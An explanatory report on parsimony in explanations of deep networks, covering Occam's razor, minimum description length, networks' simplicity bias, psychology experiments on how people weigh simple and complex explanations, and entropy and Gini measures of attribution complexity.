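# Parsimony in Explanations of Deep Networks: Occam's Razor and the Capability of the User

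## What parsimony means and how it relates to Occam's razor

In research on deep neural networks, parsimony is the simplicity of an explanation that a person receives about a network. Researchers measure its opposite, complexity, by counting things such as rules, highlighted pixels or bits. The idea of parsimony comes from Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation is preferable when several do equally well. The razor is named after William of Ockham, a fourteenth-century friar and philosopher who warned against positing more things than necessary. Simplifying an explanation of a network can make it easier to follow but can also leave much out, and the best level of detail depends partly on the reader.

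### Deep networks and the forms of explanation

A deep neural network is a program that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the label "dog", by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer consists of many units. A unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the products, applies a simple fixed function to the sum, and passes the result to the next layer. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights. It compares the network's outputs with the right answers on a set of examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

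Anyone with a trained network's weights can, with enough patience, work out any output by hand. But the weights, though a complete and exact description of the network, don't give a person a usable explanation of why it classified a photograph as a dog. *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (Ras, van Gerven and Haselager, 2018) contrasts deep networks with decision trees, where a reader can follow the inference from one question to the next. A deep network may have millions of weights, and the effect of each depends on the others, on how the layers connect and on the course of the training.

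An explanation is therefore something a person adds to the network. According to *Explainable Deep Learning*, a field guide for newcomers (Ras, Xie and colleagues, 2020), any information is an explanation if it helps a user understand, and tell others, why a network decides as it does. Some explanations are sets of rules, for instance "if the applicant has missed two payments and earns less than 20,000, the network refuses the loan". One way to get such rules is to feed the network inputs, record its outputs and fit rules to the input-output pairs, without looking inside the network. Another is to extract rules for each layer and merge them. A rule set that imitates a network is a surrogate, a simpler model used in its place.

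An attribution is a score for how much an input feature contributed to an output, and a heatmap shows these scores laid over an image. A researcher can compute the scores by blanking out part of the input and recording how much the output changes.

Other explanations describe the network's internal parts. In activation maximisation, a researcher keeps the weights fixed and alters the input until a chosen unit responds as strongly as possible. The resulting image suggests what that unit detects. Engineers can also build a network so that its internal parts are easier to interpret.

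### The 2018 definition and its users

From a survey of the literature, Ras and colleagues drew up a list of properties that any explanation method should have. Fidelity is the degree to which the explanation agrees with what the network does, and they call it arguably the most important. Interpretability is the extent to which a user gains true insight, and it has two parts. One is clarity, meaning that the explanation is unambiguous. The other is parsimony, meaning that it is simple. They link parsimony to Occam's razor and add that its best degree can depend in part on the user's capabilities. (The list also includes the range of networks that a method can handle and the range of questions that it can answer.)

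An explanation can have one of these properties without another. "The network refuses everyone under 25" is simple and unambiguous, but it may be false. A heatmap with a single bright patch over a dog's ear is simple but ambiguous, because one viewer may take the patch to mean the ear's shape and another its texture. Ras and colleagues regard such ambiguity as inherent in visual explanations, even among users of the same type.

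They distinguish six types of user, and illustrate them with a self-driving car:

- the engineer, who develops the network that recognises objects on the road;
- the developer, who builds that network into a planning system, which decides what actions the car takes;
- the owner, here the company that acquires the planning system and produces the car;
- the end user, who buys the car and travels in it;
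- the data subjects, such as pedestrians whom the car's cameras record;
- the stakeholders, such as legislators and insurers, who have no direct part in the system but a reasonable interest in it.

Engineers and developers count as experts and the other four types as lay users, though one person may belong to several types. An engineer wants to know how a setting affects performance or where a fault lies. Data subjects mostly have ethical concerns about the consequences of an output, and European data-protection law entitles them to concise and intelligible information.

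It is hard to decide how simple an explanation should be. Ras and colleagues say that a rule set is more parsimonious if it is "small enough" than if it is "too large", but that these phrases are difficult to quantify formally and that the answer also depends on whether the reader is an expert or a lay person. For attributions, they say only that a picture of just the significant scores is more parsimonious than a picture of all of them. A designer can therefore use the 2018 definition to judge which of two rule sets is simpler, at least when one is a shortened version of the other, but not to measure how simple a rule set is or to decide when to stop cutting.

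Ras and colleagues add in the field guide that users' expertise in deep learning and the requirements of their domain "define the appropriate trade-off between fidelity and parsimony". Specialists in deep learning want technical detail that suggests how to revise the network, while ordinary users mostly want to check that it works reasonably. Expertise in other fields also counts. A doctor may know nothing about layers and weights and still need enough detail to follow the reasoning behind a diagnosis. The right amount of detail also depends on how much time the user has. A driver who may have to take the wheel needs an explanation they can absorb at once, whereas an investigator who looks into a wrong decision afterwards needs to inspect it in depth.

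This is advice to designers, and the field guide presents no experiment that tests it. It also treats fidelity and parsimony as a trade-off, though they do not always conflict. For example, removing a condition that never affects a rule set's answers loses no fidelity. Occam's razor in its strict form covers only such cases, where the simpler explanation does equally well. If a cut makes the explanation less accurate, the razor alone cannot determine whether the cut is worthwhile.

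### Simplicity as evidence and simplicity as economy

Philosophers use Occam's razor in two ways, which Baker distinguishes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Simplicity*. The epistemic principle is that it is rational to believe the simpler of two theories, which requires a reason to think that simpler theories are more often true. The methodological principle is that it is rational to adopt the simpler theory as a working tool. A practical reason is enough for this, such as that a concise theory is easier to use and manipulate. This report calls the first use simplicity as evidence and the second simplicity as economy. Choosing an explanation because it saves the reader effort falls under the second.

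Elliott Sober, a philosopher of science, writes in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science that people find simple theories beautiful and easy to understand, but that this does not show why simplicity should bear on truth. Simplicity does serve as evidence in some settings, such as curve fitting, where the justification is statistical. A curve with many adjustable parameters can pass through every data point, noise included, and then predict new points badly. A simpler curve fits the old points less closely but often predicts new ones better.

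A network whose weights are all open to inspection is an unusual case for Occam's razor, because an engineer can test competing accounts of a decision directly, while an astronomer comparing two theories of planetary motion cannot look up the answer. Suppose one account of a loan decision mentions only the applicant's income and another mentions income and missed payments. The engineer can change the number of missed payments, run the network again and see whether the output changes. If it does, missed payments influenced the decision, and the shorter account's brevity is no evidence that they didn't. If two accounts match the network equally well on everything they cover, they are equally true, and the only reason to give the shorter one is economy.

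Sober also distinguishes a "razor of silence," which recommends saying nothing about a cause that the facts do not require, from a "razor of denial," which recommends saying that the cause is absent. If missed payments also counted against an applicant, the explanation "Income counted against the applicant" could still be true, but "Only income counted against the applicant" would be false. Short explanations of networks often leave unclear whether an omitted cause had no influence. For example, a viewer of a heatmap that shows only the ten highest scores cannot tell whether the blank pixels had no effect or a smaller one.

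Simplicity counts as evidence again when an explanation makes claims about inputs that nobody has tried. An engineer who knows a network's weights can compute its output for any given input, but there are too many possible inputs to compute them all. Thirty yes-or-no features allow more than a billion combinations, and a small black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels allows 2<sup>784</sup>. Without a mathematical proof, a rule about how the network treats all loan applicants is therefore a hypothesis based on a sample.

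Even in a much smaller system, many functions can agree on a sample of inputs and differ on the rest. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, studied functions that give a yes-or-no answer to seven yes-or-no inputs. There are 128 possible inputs, and if the answers to 64 of them are fixed, about 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> functions still fit. A surrogate that has matched a network on 64 inputs is only one of these functions. Anyone who expects it to match on the other 64 because it is simple is treating simplicity as evidence, and this expectation needs support from what is known about networks and their data.

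### A sum that balances length against errors

The minimum description length principle, or MDL, puts numbers on the balance between a simple account and an accurate one. In the tutorial by Grünwald, *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, the starting point is that any regularity in data makes a shorter description of the data possible. A sequence that repeats 0001 for 10,000 digits fits into a one-line program, whereas the results of 10,000 coin tosses almost certainly do not compress at all. In its basic two-part form, the principle tells the investigator to choose the hypothesis *H* that minimises

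*L*(*H*) + *L*(*D*|*H*)

Here *L*(*H*) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis, and *L*(*D*|*H*) is the number needed to state the data *D* to someone who already has the hypothesis. If the hypothesis fits well, only its errors remain to be stated, so the second term is small.

Suppose a network has answered yes or no to 1,000 loan applications, and two rules imitate it. The first rule takes 40 bits to state and gets 10 answers wrong. The second takes 90 bits and gets 2 wrong. Correcting an error only requires identifying which answer to reverse, which takes about 10 bits for 1,000 answers, since 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024. The left half of the table shows the total bits for each rule and its corrections. The right half shows the totals for 500 applications at the same error rates, where each correction takes about 9 bits.

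| | 40-bit rule, 1,000 answers | 90-bit rule, 1,000 answers | 40-bit rule, 500 answers | 90-bit rule, 500 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 10 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Bits for corrections | about 100 | about 20 | about 45 | about 9 |
| Total bits | about 140 | about 110 | about 85 | about 99 |

For 1,000 applications, MDL selects the longer rule because its 50 extra bits save eight corrections, worth about 80 bits. For 500 applications, it selects the shorter rule, although the rules and their accuracy are the same. MDL therefore favours a longer hypothesis once there is enough data for it to save more bits in corrections than its extra length adds.

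The result also depends on the code. Grünwald points out that the same hypothesis can be very long in one code and short in another. A code with a symbol for "ratio of debt to income" can state a rule about that ratio briefly, while a code without one must spell out the division. For any two general-purpose programming languages, a theorem guarantees that the lengths of the shortest programs for the same data differ by no more than a constant that doesn't depend on the data. The choice of language therefore matters little for very long data, but the theorem is little help with small samples, where the constant may exceed the difference in length between two rules.

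This sum does not depend on who reads the rule. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes MDL as a formalisation of Occam's razor and presents the two-part code as a message from Alice to Bob, who share a code in advance. Bob decodes every message without tiring, losing his place in a long rule or failing to recognise a term, and a bit of rule counts the same as a bit of correction. MDL therefore selects the 90-bit rule for both the engineer and the refused applicant. It gives "small enough" a definite meaning, which the 2018 definition lacked, but it does so by leaving out the user, on whom the answer partly depends according to Ras and colleagues.

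### The simplicity of what a network learns

A network can also be simple in the sense that it computes a simple function, regardless of how anyone explains it. The result by Mingard and colleagues, physicists at the University of Oxford, concerns this kind of simplicity. They asked why networks with far more weights than training examples predict new cases well, when by the ordinary logic of curve fitting they should fit the noise and fail.

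They measured the complexity of a function on seven yes-or-no inputs by writing its 128 answers in a row and seeing how far a compression method could shorten the row. Then they gave networks random weights 100 million times and recorded which functions came out. A given simple function came out far more often than a given complex one, with each additional bit of complexity roughly halving the probability. Each additional bit also doubles the number of functions, so the two effects cancel, and an untrained network is about as likely to produce a function of low complexity as one of high complexity. Without this preference for simple functions, nearly all the functions produced would be complex, because complex functions are far more numerous.

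To test whether this preference is why networks predict well, the group weakened it by using a type of unit for which a wider spread of initial weights makes the preference milder. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. When the correct function was simple, networks with the weaker preference made many more errors, even though the simplest functions were still, by the group's estimate, about 10<sup>25</sup> times more probable in them than the average function. When the correct function was very complex, all the networks did poorly. Experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, two standard collections of small images, showed a similar pattern, though these systems were too large for the full calculation. Ard Louis, one of the physicists, notes in an account for the University of Oxford that deep networks do no better than random guessing when averaged over all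 possible yes-or-no functions. The preference helps because real-world data tend to have structure.

None of this makes a network easy to explain. The networks in the seven-input experiment had ten layers of 40 units, with more than 10,000 weights in total, yet a list of 128 answers fully describes what such a network does. The simplicity is in that list, and a person who looks at the weights will not see it. A function that compresses well for a computer also might not compress into terms that a data subject knows.

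The result does give some support to using simplicity as evidence. If networks tend towards simple functions, a simple surrogate that has passed many tests is more likely to hold on untried inputs than one picked at random from all the functions that fit. How much more likely depends on the network and the task. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) used a procedure that learns new unit functions for particular tasks. For image classification, the learned functions were nearly the same as the standard ones. For tables of data and predicting numerical quantities, among other tasks, they favoured greater complexity and performed better. Loan applications usually come as tables, so an explainer has less reason to trust a simple rule there. Yang and colleagues also note that researchers still dispute whether Occam-style reasoning holds for networks with so many weights. In their own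 experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a companion set with more categories, however, a measure of description length had correlations above 0.9 with the error on new images.

### Parsimony in science more widely

Scientists have also begun to reconsider the razor for their own models. In *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, a review in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) distinguish two senses in which scientists call a model parsimonious. A model is parsimonious by constraints if it is inflexible and could fit few patterns of data; they include short description length in this sense. A model is parsimonious by components if it has few meaningful parts, such as causes or variables. A model can be parsimonious in one sense but not the other. For example, quantum electrodynamics makes extremely precise predictions but has many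 theoretical components, so it is parsimonious by constraints but complex by components.

Dubova and colleagues study models of the world, but much of what they find also applies to surrogates, which model a network instead. Parsimony by components often does help people understand a model, since human memory and attention are limited, and laypeople often prefer explanations with fewer causes. Small decision trees have helped doctors decide which accident victims to treat first. But a model with a single parameter can trace anything from a straight line to the outline of an elephant, and nobody could say what that parameter means. Academic economists have drawn faulty conclusions from a linear regression with one variable without noticing. A large model in which only a few parameters respond to any given input can also be easier to read than a small one in which every parameter responds to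 every input. Dubova and colleagues conclude that parsimony is not a reliable proxy for interpretability.

They do not propose abandoning parsimony. One strategy they recommend is to fit a complex model first and then compress it into a simpler one, which can capture structure that a simple model fitted directly to the data would miss. For example, psychologists fitted a complex machine-learning model to roughly 40 million moral decisions from an online experiment and used it to refine simpler theories of moral judgment. Rule extraction also starts with a complex model, the network, and derives a simpler one from it.

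In their review, Dubova and colleagues also make the point that Ras and colleagues made about explanations. One computational model of working memory contains thousands of simulated neurons and is hard to interpret neuron by neuron. A scientist who knows which brain areas the neurons belong to can interpret it area by area and learn a good deal. The model has the same number of components either way, and Dubova and colleagues observe that neither form of parsimony accounts for the expertise and prior knowledge that make the difference.

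## One disease or two: how people judge simple and complex explanations

Readers may accept a simple explanation because it is simple or because they already thought it likely. Psychologists separate these two reasons by inventing diseases that nobody has prior knowledge of. In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) asked students to imagine being doctors on Zorg, a planet of 750 inhabitants. Their patient, Treda, has sore minttels and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms. Morad's disease always causes sore minttels but never spots, a Humel infection always causes spots but never sore minttels, and nothing else causes either symptom. Treda could have Tritchet's syndrome or the other two diseases together, and the students chose the explanation they found most satisfying. Lombrozo defined simplicity as the number of causes, so the single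 disease was the simpler explanation.

The first of four experiments had 48 students, some of whom did not know how common the diseases were. Of these, 96% chose the single disease. Many said that one disease was more likely than two, which is a sensible guess if all three diseases are about equally common. To find out whether simplicity had any influence beyond that guess, Lombrozo gave another 144 students the base rate of each disease, meaning the number of aliens who had it. Eight groups of 18 students each received a different set of base rates.

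### When the single disease is the better bet

If aliens catch the diseases independently, the share with both diseases of the pair is the product of the two separate shares. Suppose each of the three diseases affects 50 of the 750 aliens, or 1 in 15. The share with the pair is then

1/15 × 1/15 = 1/225

which is about 3 aliens. The single disease affects 50, so the odds are 15 to 1 in its favour.

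Now suppose the single disease still affects 50 aliens, but the diseases of the pair affect 268 and 280. The share with both is

268/750 × 280/750 ≈ 0.133

or about 100 aliens, and the pair is twice as likely as the single disease. (About 7 aliens have all three diseases and belong to both groups.) Treda's symptoms do not change these odds, because every alien in either group has both symptoms.

It is therefore rational to prefer the single disease as long as its share is larger than the product of the other two diseases' shares. If the single disease affects 1 in 15 people, the pair becomes more likely only when each of its diseases affects more than about a quarter of the population. A doctor who knows only that all the diseases are rare has good reason to favor a single disease. The table shows what the students did in five of the eight settings.

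| Aliens with the single disease | Aliens with each disease of the pair | Aliens with both diseases of the pair | Students who chose the single disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 and 50 | about 3 | 94% |
| 50 | 195 and 214 | about 56 | 89% |
| 50 | 250 and 220 | about 73 | 61% |
| 50 | 268 and 280 | about 100 | 67% |
| 50 | 610 and 620 | about 504 | 39% |

The students responded to the base rates, but not enough. When the pair was ten times as likely, 7 of the 18 still chose the single disease. Most of the students could have done the calculation, since 69% of all the students solved a separate problem that required the same kind of multiplication. Those who solved it were not significantly more likely to choose the pair.

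### The factor of four

To measure the bias, Lombrozo assumed that the share of a group choosing an explanation matches the probability the group gives it. When the pair was twice as likely, one third of an unbiased group would have chosen the single disease. Instead, two thirds of the students chose it, as if they had favored it four to one before considering how likely each explanation was. Across all eight settings the estimate was also about four, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.3 to 6.

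Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019) later described this result more strongly in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*. They wrote that people would not accept the complex explanation unless the odds favoured it by at least a factor of four. The original experiment found no such threshold, since 39% of the students chose the pair of diseases even when it was only one and a half times as likely as the single disease. The factor of four describes how strongly a group leans towards the simple explanation, and it depends on the assumption about how groups divide.

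The bias also varied with how the students learned the base rates. In the third experiment, 108 students learned them by watching 75 aliens being tested for each disease on a screen, a few at a time, rather than from figures. The corresponding estimate of the bias was about two.

Afterwards these students estimated how common each disease had been. The true figure for the single disease was 7%. Where the pair was twice as likely, students who had chosen the pair put the single disease at 8% on average, and students who had chosen the single disease put it at 19%. Where the pair was ten times as likely, the averages were 10% and 29%. The second difference was not statistically significant by itself, but the effect was clear when the two settings were combined. The students who overestimated the single disease made no similar error about the other two, so a generally poor memory is unlikely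 to explain the overestimate.

The bias shrank when Lombrozo removed the need to calculate. In the fourth experiment, 24 students read that about 73 aliens had both diseases in the pair and 50 had the single disease. Only 17% chose the single disease, compared with 61% of students who saw the same base rates but weren't told how many aliens had both diseases. Asking for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. Among students asked for the "most likely" explanation, those who failed the arithmetic problem were more likely to choose the single disease.

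Lombrozo also discusses a 1994 thesis by David Lagnado, in which 20 computer science graduate students received the joint probabilities directly. None preferred the simpler explanation when it was less probable. Their training may have helped, but each student also saw several versions of the problem with different odds, which made it obvious that the problem was about probability.

### All causes or only unexplained ones

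Counting causes is harder when one cause explains another. Suppose Billy is tired because of insomnia and eating less because of a loss of appetite. Depression might have caused both the insomnia and the loss of appetite. Adding depression to the explanation raises the number of causes from two to three but lowers the number of unexplained causes from two to one. Pacer and Lombrozo, in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* (2017), call an explanation with fewer causes in total node-simpler and one with fewer unexplained causes root-simpler. Lombrozo's earlier experiments could not distinguish between the two counts, because one disease is simpler than two by either.

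Pacer and Lombrozo separated them with two arrangements of invented diseases, and analysed the answers of 36 people who passed their comprehension checks. In the first arrangement, two diseases together produced the symptoms, and a third, Hummel's disease, could cause both of them. An explanation that included Hummel's disease had three causes, one of them unexplained, while an explanation without it had two, both unexplained. If people counted all causes, they would have left Hummel's disease out, but 83% included it.

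In the second arrangement, Hummel's disease could cause one other disease, which produced both symptoms. An explanation that included Hummel's disease had two causes instead of one, but either way one cause was unexplained. Close to half of the participants (44%) included it. In both arrangements, the number of unexplained causes predicted people's choices, and the total number of causes did not.

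In a second experiment, 291 people also saw samples of aliens, from which they could learn how often the diseases occurred together. In the first arrangement, people still chose the explanation with one unexplained cause more often than the samples warranted, a bias equivalent to odds of about two to one. In the second arrangement, their choices followed the samples.

In the third experiment, some of the 168 participants explained the symptoms before estimating how often each combination of diseases had occurred, and others estimated first. When the samples did not favour the root-simpler explanation, people who chose it distorted the frequencies more if they had explained first. This is evidence that committing to an explanation changes what people remember, and that poor memory is not the only reason for their choice.

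Pacer and Lombrozo suggest that people favour root causes because a root cause is a compact way to store and pass on information about many effects, and a good place to intervene. In line with this, their fourth experiment found a stronger preference when Hummel's disease led to the other two more reliably. Their results also complicate the measurement of parsimony. In the first arrangement, most people preferred the explanation that contains more causes and takes more words to state, which a designer who counts the items in an explanation would rank as more complex.

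### When people want more causes

Zemla and colleagues (2017), by contrast, studied real everyday explanations and concluded that people prefer complex ones. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Towards Understanding Real World Explanation*, the examples came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for plain answers. Lim (2018), in a doctoral thesis at the University of California, Los Angeles, proposed that people think an explanation should be as complex as the event it explains, which would reconcile this finding with Lombrozo's. Five studies supported the idea. But research of this kind often measures complexity by participants' own ratings, and an explanation that people rate as complex may not have more causes.

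Johnson and colleagues kept to counting causes and split the judgement into two parts. The first is the prior probability, which is how likely an explanation is before anyone has seen the evidence. The second is the fit, or likelihood, which is how probable the evidence would be if the explanation were true. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on evidence, combines them when two explanations compete:

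odds after the evidence = prior odds × ratio of the fits

A cold is more common than an allergy combined with a stomach virus, but few people with a cold have both a sneeze and a stomach ache, and the two diseases together fit those symptoms better. They are the more probable explanation only if their better fit makes up for their lower prior probability. In Lombrozo's experiments, both explanations fit the symptoms perfectly, so adding a second disease could not improve the fit.

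Johnson and colleagues proposed that people use simplicity as a cue to prior probability and complexity as a cue to fit. They tested this by asking people about diseases that "can" cause symptoms in elves and similar creatures, with answers given on a scale running five points in each direction. One group judged whether a randomly selected creature was more likely to have a single disease or a pair of diseases, and leaned 2.2 points towards the single disease. Another group judged whether a creature with the single disease or one with the pair was more likely to develop both symptoms, and leaned 1.4 points towards the pair.

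If people use both cues, their preference for one cause should weaken when causes only sometimes produce their effects, and Johnson and colleagues found that it did. The lean towards the single disease was 3.8 points when the diseases always produced their symptoms and between 2.5 and 3.0 when they only sometimes did, although the figures people were given kept the two explanations about equal in fit. People also leaned further towards one cause for physical systems, such as ultraviolet waves, than for social ones, such as the teamwork of a volleyball team. Even for social systems, they preferred the single cause overall when they judged complete explanations.

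The cue to fit is less well established than the cue to prior probability. In *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability*, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) asked 233 people for similar judgements about alien diseases, and the participants judged the simpler explanation the better fit, 81% against 66%. The researchers reproduced both results in a supplementary study and traced the difference partly to the wording of the scenarios, which suggested different assumptions about whether symptoms occur independently.

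### Why simplicity satisfies

Vrantsidis and Lombrozo wanted to know whether people like simple explanations only because they think them probable. In their first study, participants estimated the prior probability and fit of each explanation themselves. Half also rated how probable each explanation was given the symptoms, and the other half rated how satisfying it was, both on 100-point scales. After the analysis controlled for participants' estimates of prior probability and fit, the simpler explanation still scored about 28 points higher on each scale.

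The second study gave another 233 people the prior probabilities and fits as numbers, so they no longer had to guess them. The simpler explanation's advantage in rated probability fell to about 13 points, while its advantage in satisfaction was about 24 points, not significantly different from before. Raising an explanation's stated prior probability by 10 points raised its rated probability by about 5 points but its satisfaction rating by only about 2. People therefore find simple explanations satisfying partly for reasons unrelated to probability. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo suggest that such explanations may be easier to process or more pleasing, in which case this part of the preference would reflect economy rather than evidence.

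Another reason concerns the causes an explanation leaves out. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo, in *Inside Ockham's Razor* (2025), build on Sober's distinction between saying nothing about a cause and denying it. They call an explanation agnostic if it names only the causes that are present, and atheist if it also states that the others are absent. In one of their examples, a museum clock runs slow and skips hours. Misplaced spring-plugs would cause both problems, while worn gears would cause the first and a winding malfunction the second. The table gives the share of clocks that match each explanation, assuming the three faults are equally common and independent.

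| | Each fault in 20% of clocks | Each fault in 80% of clocks |
|---|---|---|
| Agnostic: single fault | 20% | 80% |
| Agnostic: pair of faults | 4% | 64% |
| Atheist: single fault, others absent | 12.8% | 3.2% |
| Atheist: pair of faults, other absent | 3.2% | 12.8% |

When faults are rare, the single fault is likelier on both readings. When faults are common, the pair is likelier on the atheist reading, because the single-fault explanation requires two faults to be absent and absences are now unusual. The psychologists stated the absences in the options, so participants should have preferred the pair when faults were common. The average participant still preferred the single fault. Among the participants whose answers could reveal a pattern, 43% consistently chose as if they had ignored the absences, and 14% correctly switched to the pair when faults were common.

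Making the absent causes matter to the outcome reduced the error, and so did giving the absence a name and an effect of its own. In a scenario about power use in a factory, some participants read that a machine was either "on" or "not on". They reversed their preference only weakly when "on" was common. Others read that the machine was in "high-power mode" or "low-power mode", each with its own wattage. They preferred the pair when high power was common about as strongly as they preferred the simpler explanation when high power was rare.

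The same distinction affects Lombrozo's original figures. In the setting where 50 aliens have the single disease and about 100 have the pair, about 20 have only the single disease, and about 93 have the pair without it. If a student took "Treda has Tritchet's syndrome" to exclude the other diseases, the odds therefore favored the pair by more than four to one. Lombrozo calculated the odds on the agnostic reading, which makes the students' bias look smaller.

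### Satisfaction and fidelity

These experiments concern causes such as diseases and worn gears, not software. Participants usually compared rival explanations, whereas a bank may give a refused applicant only one. Many features can also contribute to a network's output at once, so a short explanation and a longer one need not be rivals. Finding out how far the results carry over to networks requires experiments on explanations of networks, including the studies of user ratings discussed later.

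They do give a reason to be cautious about those ratings. A refused applicant usually cannot test the network as an engineer can, so has to judge an explanation much as the students judged Treda's illness. Suppose applicants find "your income was too low" more satisfying than an explanation that lists income, missed payments and a recent change of address. The shorter explanation may be closer to what the network did, or the applicants may like it because it is short. A satisfaction rating does not show which is true, so it is not evidence of fidelity.

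Asking applicants why they were convinced would not settle the matter either. In Lombrozo's second experiment, 15% of the students mentioned simplicity as their reason and 51% mentioned probability, including some who had chosen the less probable explanation. A low rating is equally hard to interpret, because someone who thinks of lending as a human decision with many causes may find a one-line reason inadequate even if the network used only income.

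The work on absent causes suggests that a short explanation could also name factors that had no effect. If missed payments did not affect the decision, for example, the bank could say so instead of leaving them out.

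## Heatmaps and feature scores: counting, entropy and the Gini index

Researchers can also measure an explanation's simplicity with a formula, without asking anyone how satisfying it is. Attributions suit this because they are already lists of numbers. Suppose a network refuses a loan, and an attribution method scores the applicant's income at 0.7 and missed payments, a recent change of address and a short time in the current job at 0.1 each. For a second applicant, all four features score 0.25. The first attribution looks simpler because income accounts for most of it, but the common measures differ on whether it is simpler and by how much.

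### Counting, entropy and the Gini index

The most direct measure of complexity is the number of features that score above some threshold. With a threshold of 0.05, both attributions have four such features, so they are equally complex. With a threshold of 0.15, the first has one and the second has four, so the first is simpler. With a threshold of 0.3, the first still has one but the second has none, so the second is simpler.

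Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, proposed a measure that needs no threshold. They ignore the sign of each score and divide its size by the total, which gives each feature a share *p<sub>i</sub>*. The complexity of the attribution is the Shannon entropy of these shares:

*H* = −Σ *p<sub>i</sub>* log<sub>2</sub> *p<sub>i</sub>*

Entropy is zero when one feature has the whole score and reaches its maximum, log<sub>2</sub> *n* for *n* features, when all the scores are equal. For the first applicant it is

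0.7 × 0.515 + 3 × (0.1 × 3.322) ≈ 1.36 bits

and for the second it is 2 bits. (Bhatt and colleagues use natural logarithms, which turn these figures into 0.94 and 1.39 without changing any comparison.) Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the number of equal scores that would be just as spread out. That number is about 2.6 for the first applicant and 4 for the second.

The third measure is the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, apply it to the sizes of the scores. With the sizes in order from the smallest, *a*<sub>1</sub>, to the largest, *a<sub>n</sub>*, the index is

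*G* = Σ (2*i* − *n* − 1) *a<sub>i</sub>* / (*n* Σ *a<sub>i</sub>*)

The Gini index is (−0.3 − 0.1 + 0.1 + 2.1) / 4 = 0.45 for the first applicant and 0 for the second. A sparser attribution has a higher Gini index and a lower entropy. The maximum Gini index is 1 − 1/*n*, which is 0.75 for four features and almost 1 for a picture with thousands of pixels.

The table adds two more attributions to the original pair.

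| Scores | Features above 0.05 | Entropy in bits | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 4 | 1.36 | 0.45 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 4 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.79, 0.07, 0.07, 0.07 | 4 | 1.07 | 0.54 |

Entropy and the Gini index usually give the same ranking, but they order the last two rows differently. Two equal reasons are simpler than one large reason with three tiny ones when measured by entropy, but more complex when measured by the Gini index.

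The two measures also differ when an input contains many irrelevant features. Adding four features with a score of zero to the second applicant's attribution leaves its entropy at 2 bits but raises its Gini index from 0 to 0.5. Chalasani and colleagues had this problem with MNIST, whose images of handwritten digits are mostly black. Attributions for such images can have a high Gini index regardless of the network, so they compared changes in the index between networks instead of its absolute level.

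### Position, sign and layout

All three measures use only the sizes of the scores. If the method had given 0.7 to the change of address and 0.1 to income, the count, the entropy and the Gini index would not change, but the explanation would be very different. In a two-feature example from Bhatt and colleagues, one method assigns the whole score to the first feature and another assigns it all to the second. Both attributions have an entropy of zero, the lowest possible, though they contradict each other. Their average has the highest possible entropy.

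This matters because averaging several attributions can reduce their errors. Bhatt and colleagues therefore designed a procedure that starts from the individual attributions and moves step by step towards their average, accepting a step only if it lowers the entropy. The result is at least as simple as any of the originals, but it may be some distance from the average.

Ignoring the sign hides another difference. If income counted against an applicant and a long time in the same job counted in favour, a reader has to weigh one against the other. Two reasons for refusal with scores of those sizes would have the same entropy but be easier to sum up.

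The arrangement of the scores in a heatmap also matters. If the left half of a 100 by 100 pixel heatmap scores 1 and the right half 0, a viewer can describe it in a few words. Shuffling the pixels at random turns it into meaningless speckle, but half the pixels still score 1, the entropy is still about 12.3 bits and the Gini index is still 0.5. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), which sets out many such measures in a common notation, describes entropy as convenient to compute but possibly at odds with how people think of complexity. It also notes that some researchers have used "complexity" for visual clarity instead.

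The size of a compressed image file does depend on layout. Like the compression method that Mingard and colleagues applied to a network's answers, it estimates description length. The two-part heatmap compresses to very little, while the shuffled one needs about 10,000 bits, roughly one for each pixel. File size and entropy can even give opposite results. A heatmap with the same score at every pixel has maximum entropy but about the shortest possible description. However, file size depends on the file format, and it is useless for four loan features because the file's fixed overhead outweighs the scores. It can also be small for a heatmap that means nothing to a viewer, such as a fine checkerboard.

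### Effective complexity

Another approach is to run the network and find out how many of the scored features it needs. In *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020) rank the features by the size of their scores, keep the top *k* at their actual values and let the others vary. They define effective complexity as the smallest *k* for which the expected error in the output stays below a chosen tolerance.

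To apply this to the loans, we assume that each feature is a yes-or-no fact against the applicant, and that the network adds up the weights of the facts that hold. We also assume that the weights equal the attribution scores and that all four facts hold, so the output is 1. If we fix the first applicant's income and decide the other three facts by tossing coins, the average squared error is 0.03, so with a tolerance of 0.05 the effective complexity is 1. For the second applicant, whose facts have equal weights, the error is about 0.19 with one feature fixed, 0.09 with two and 0.03 with three, so the effective complexity is 3. These results also depend on the researcher's choice of tolerance, and a tolerance of 0.02 raises them to 2 and 4.

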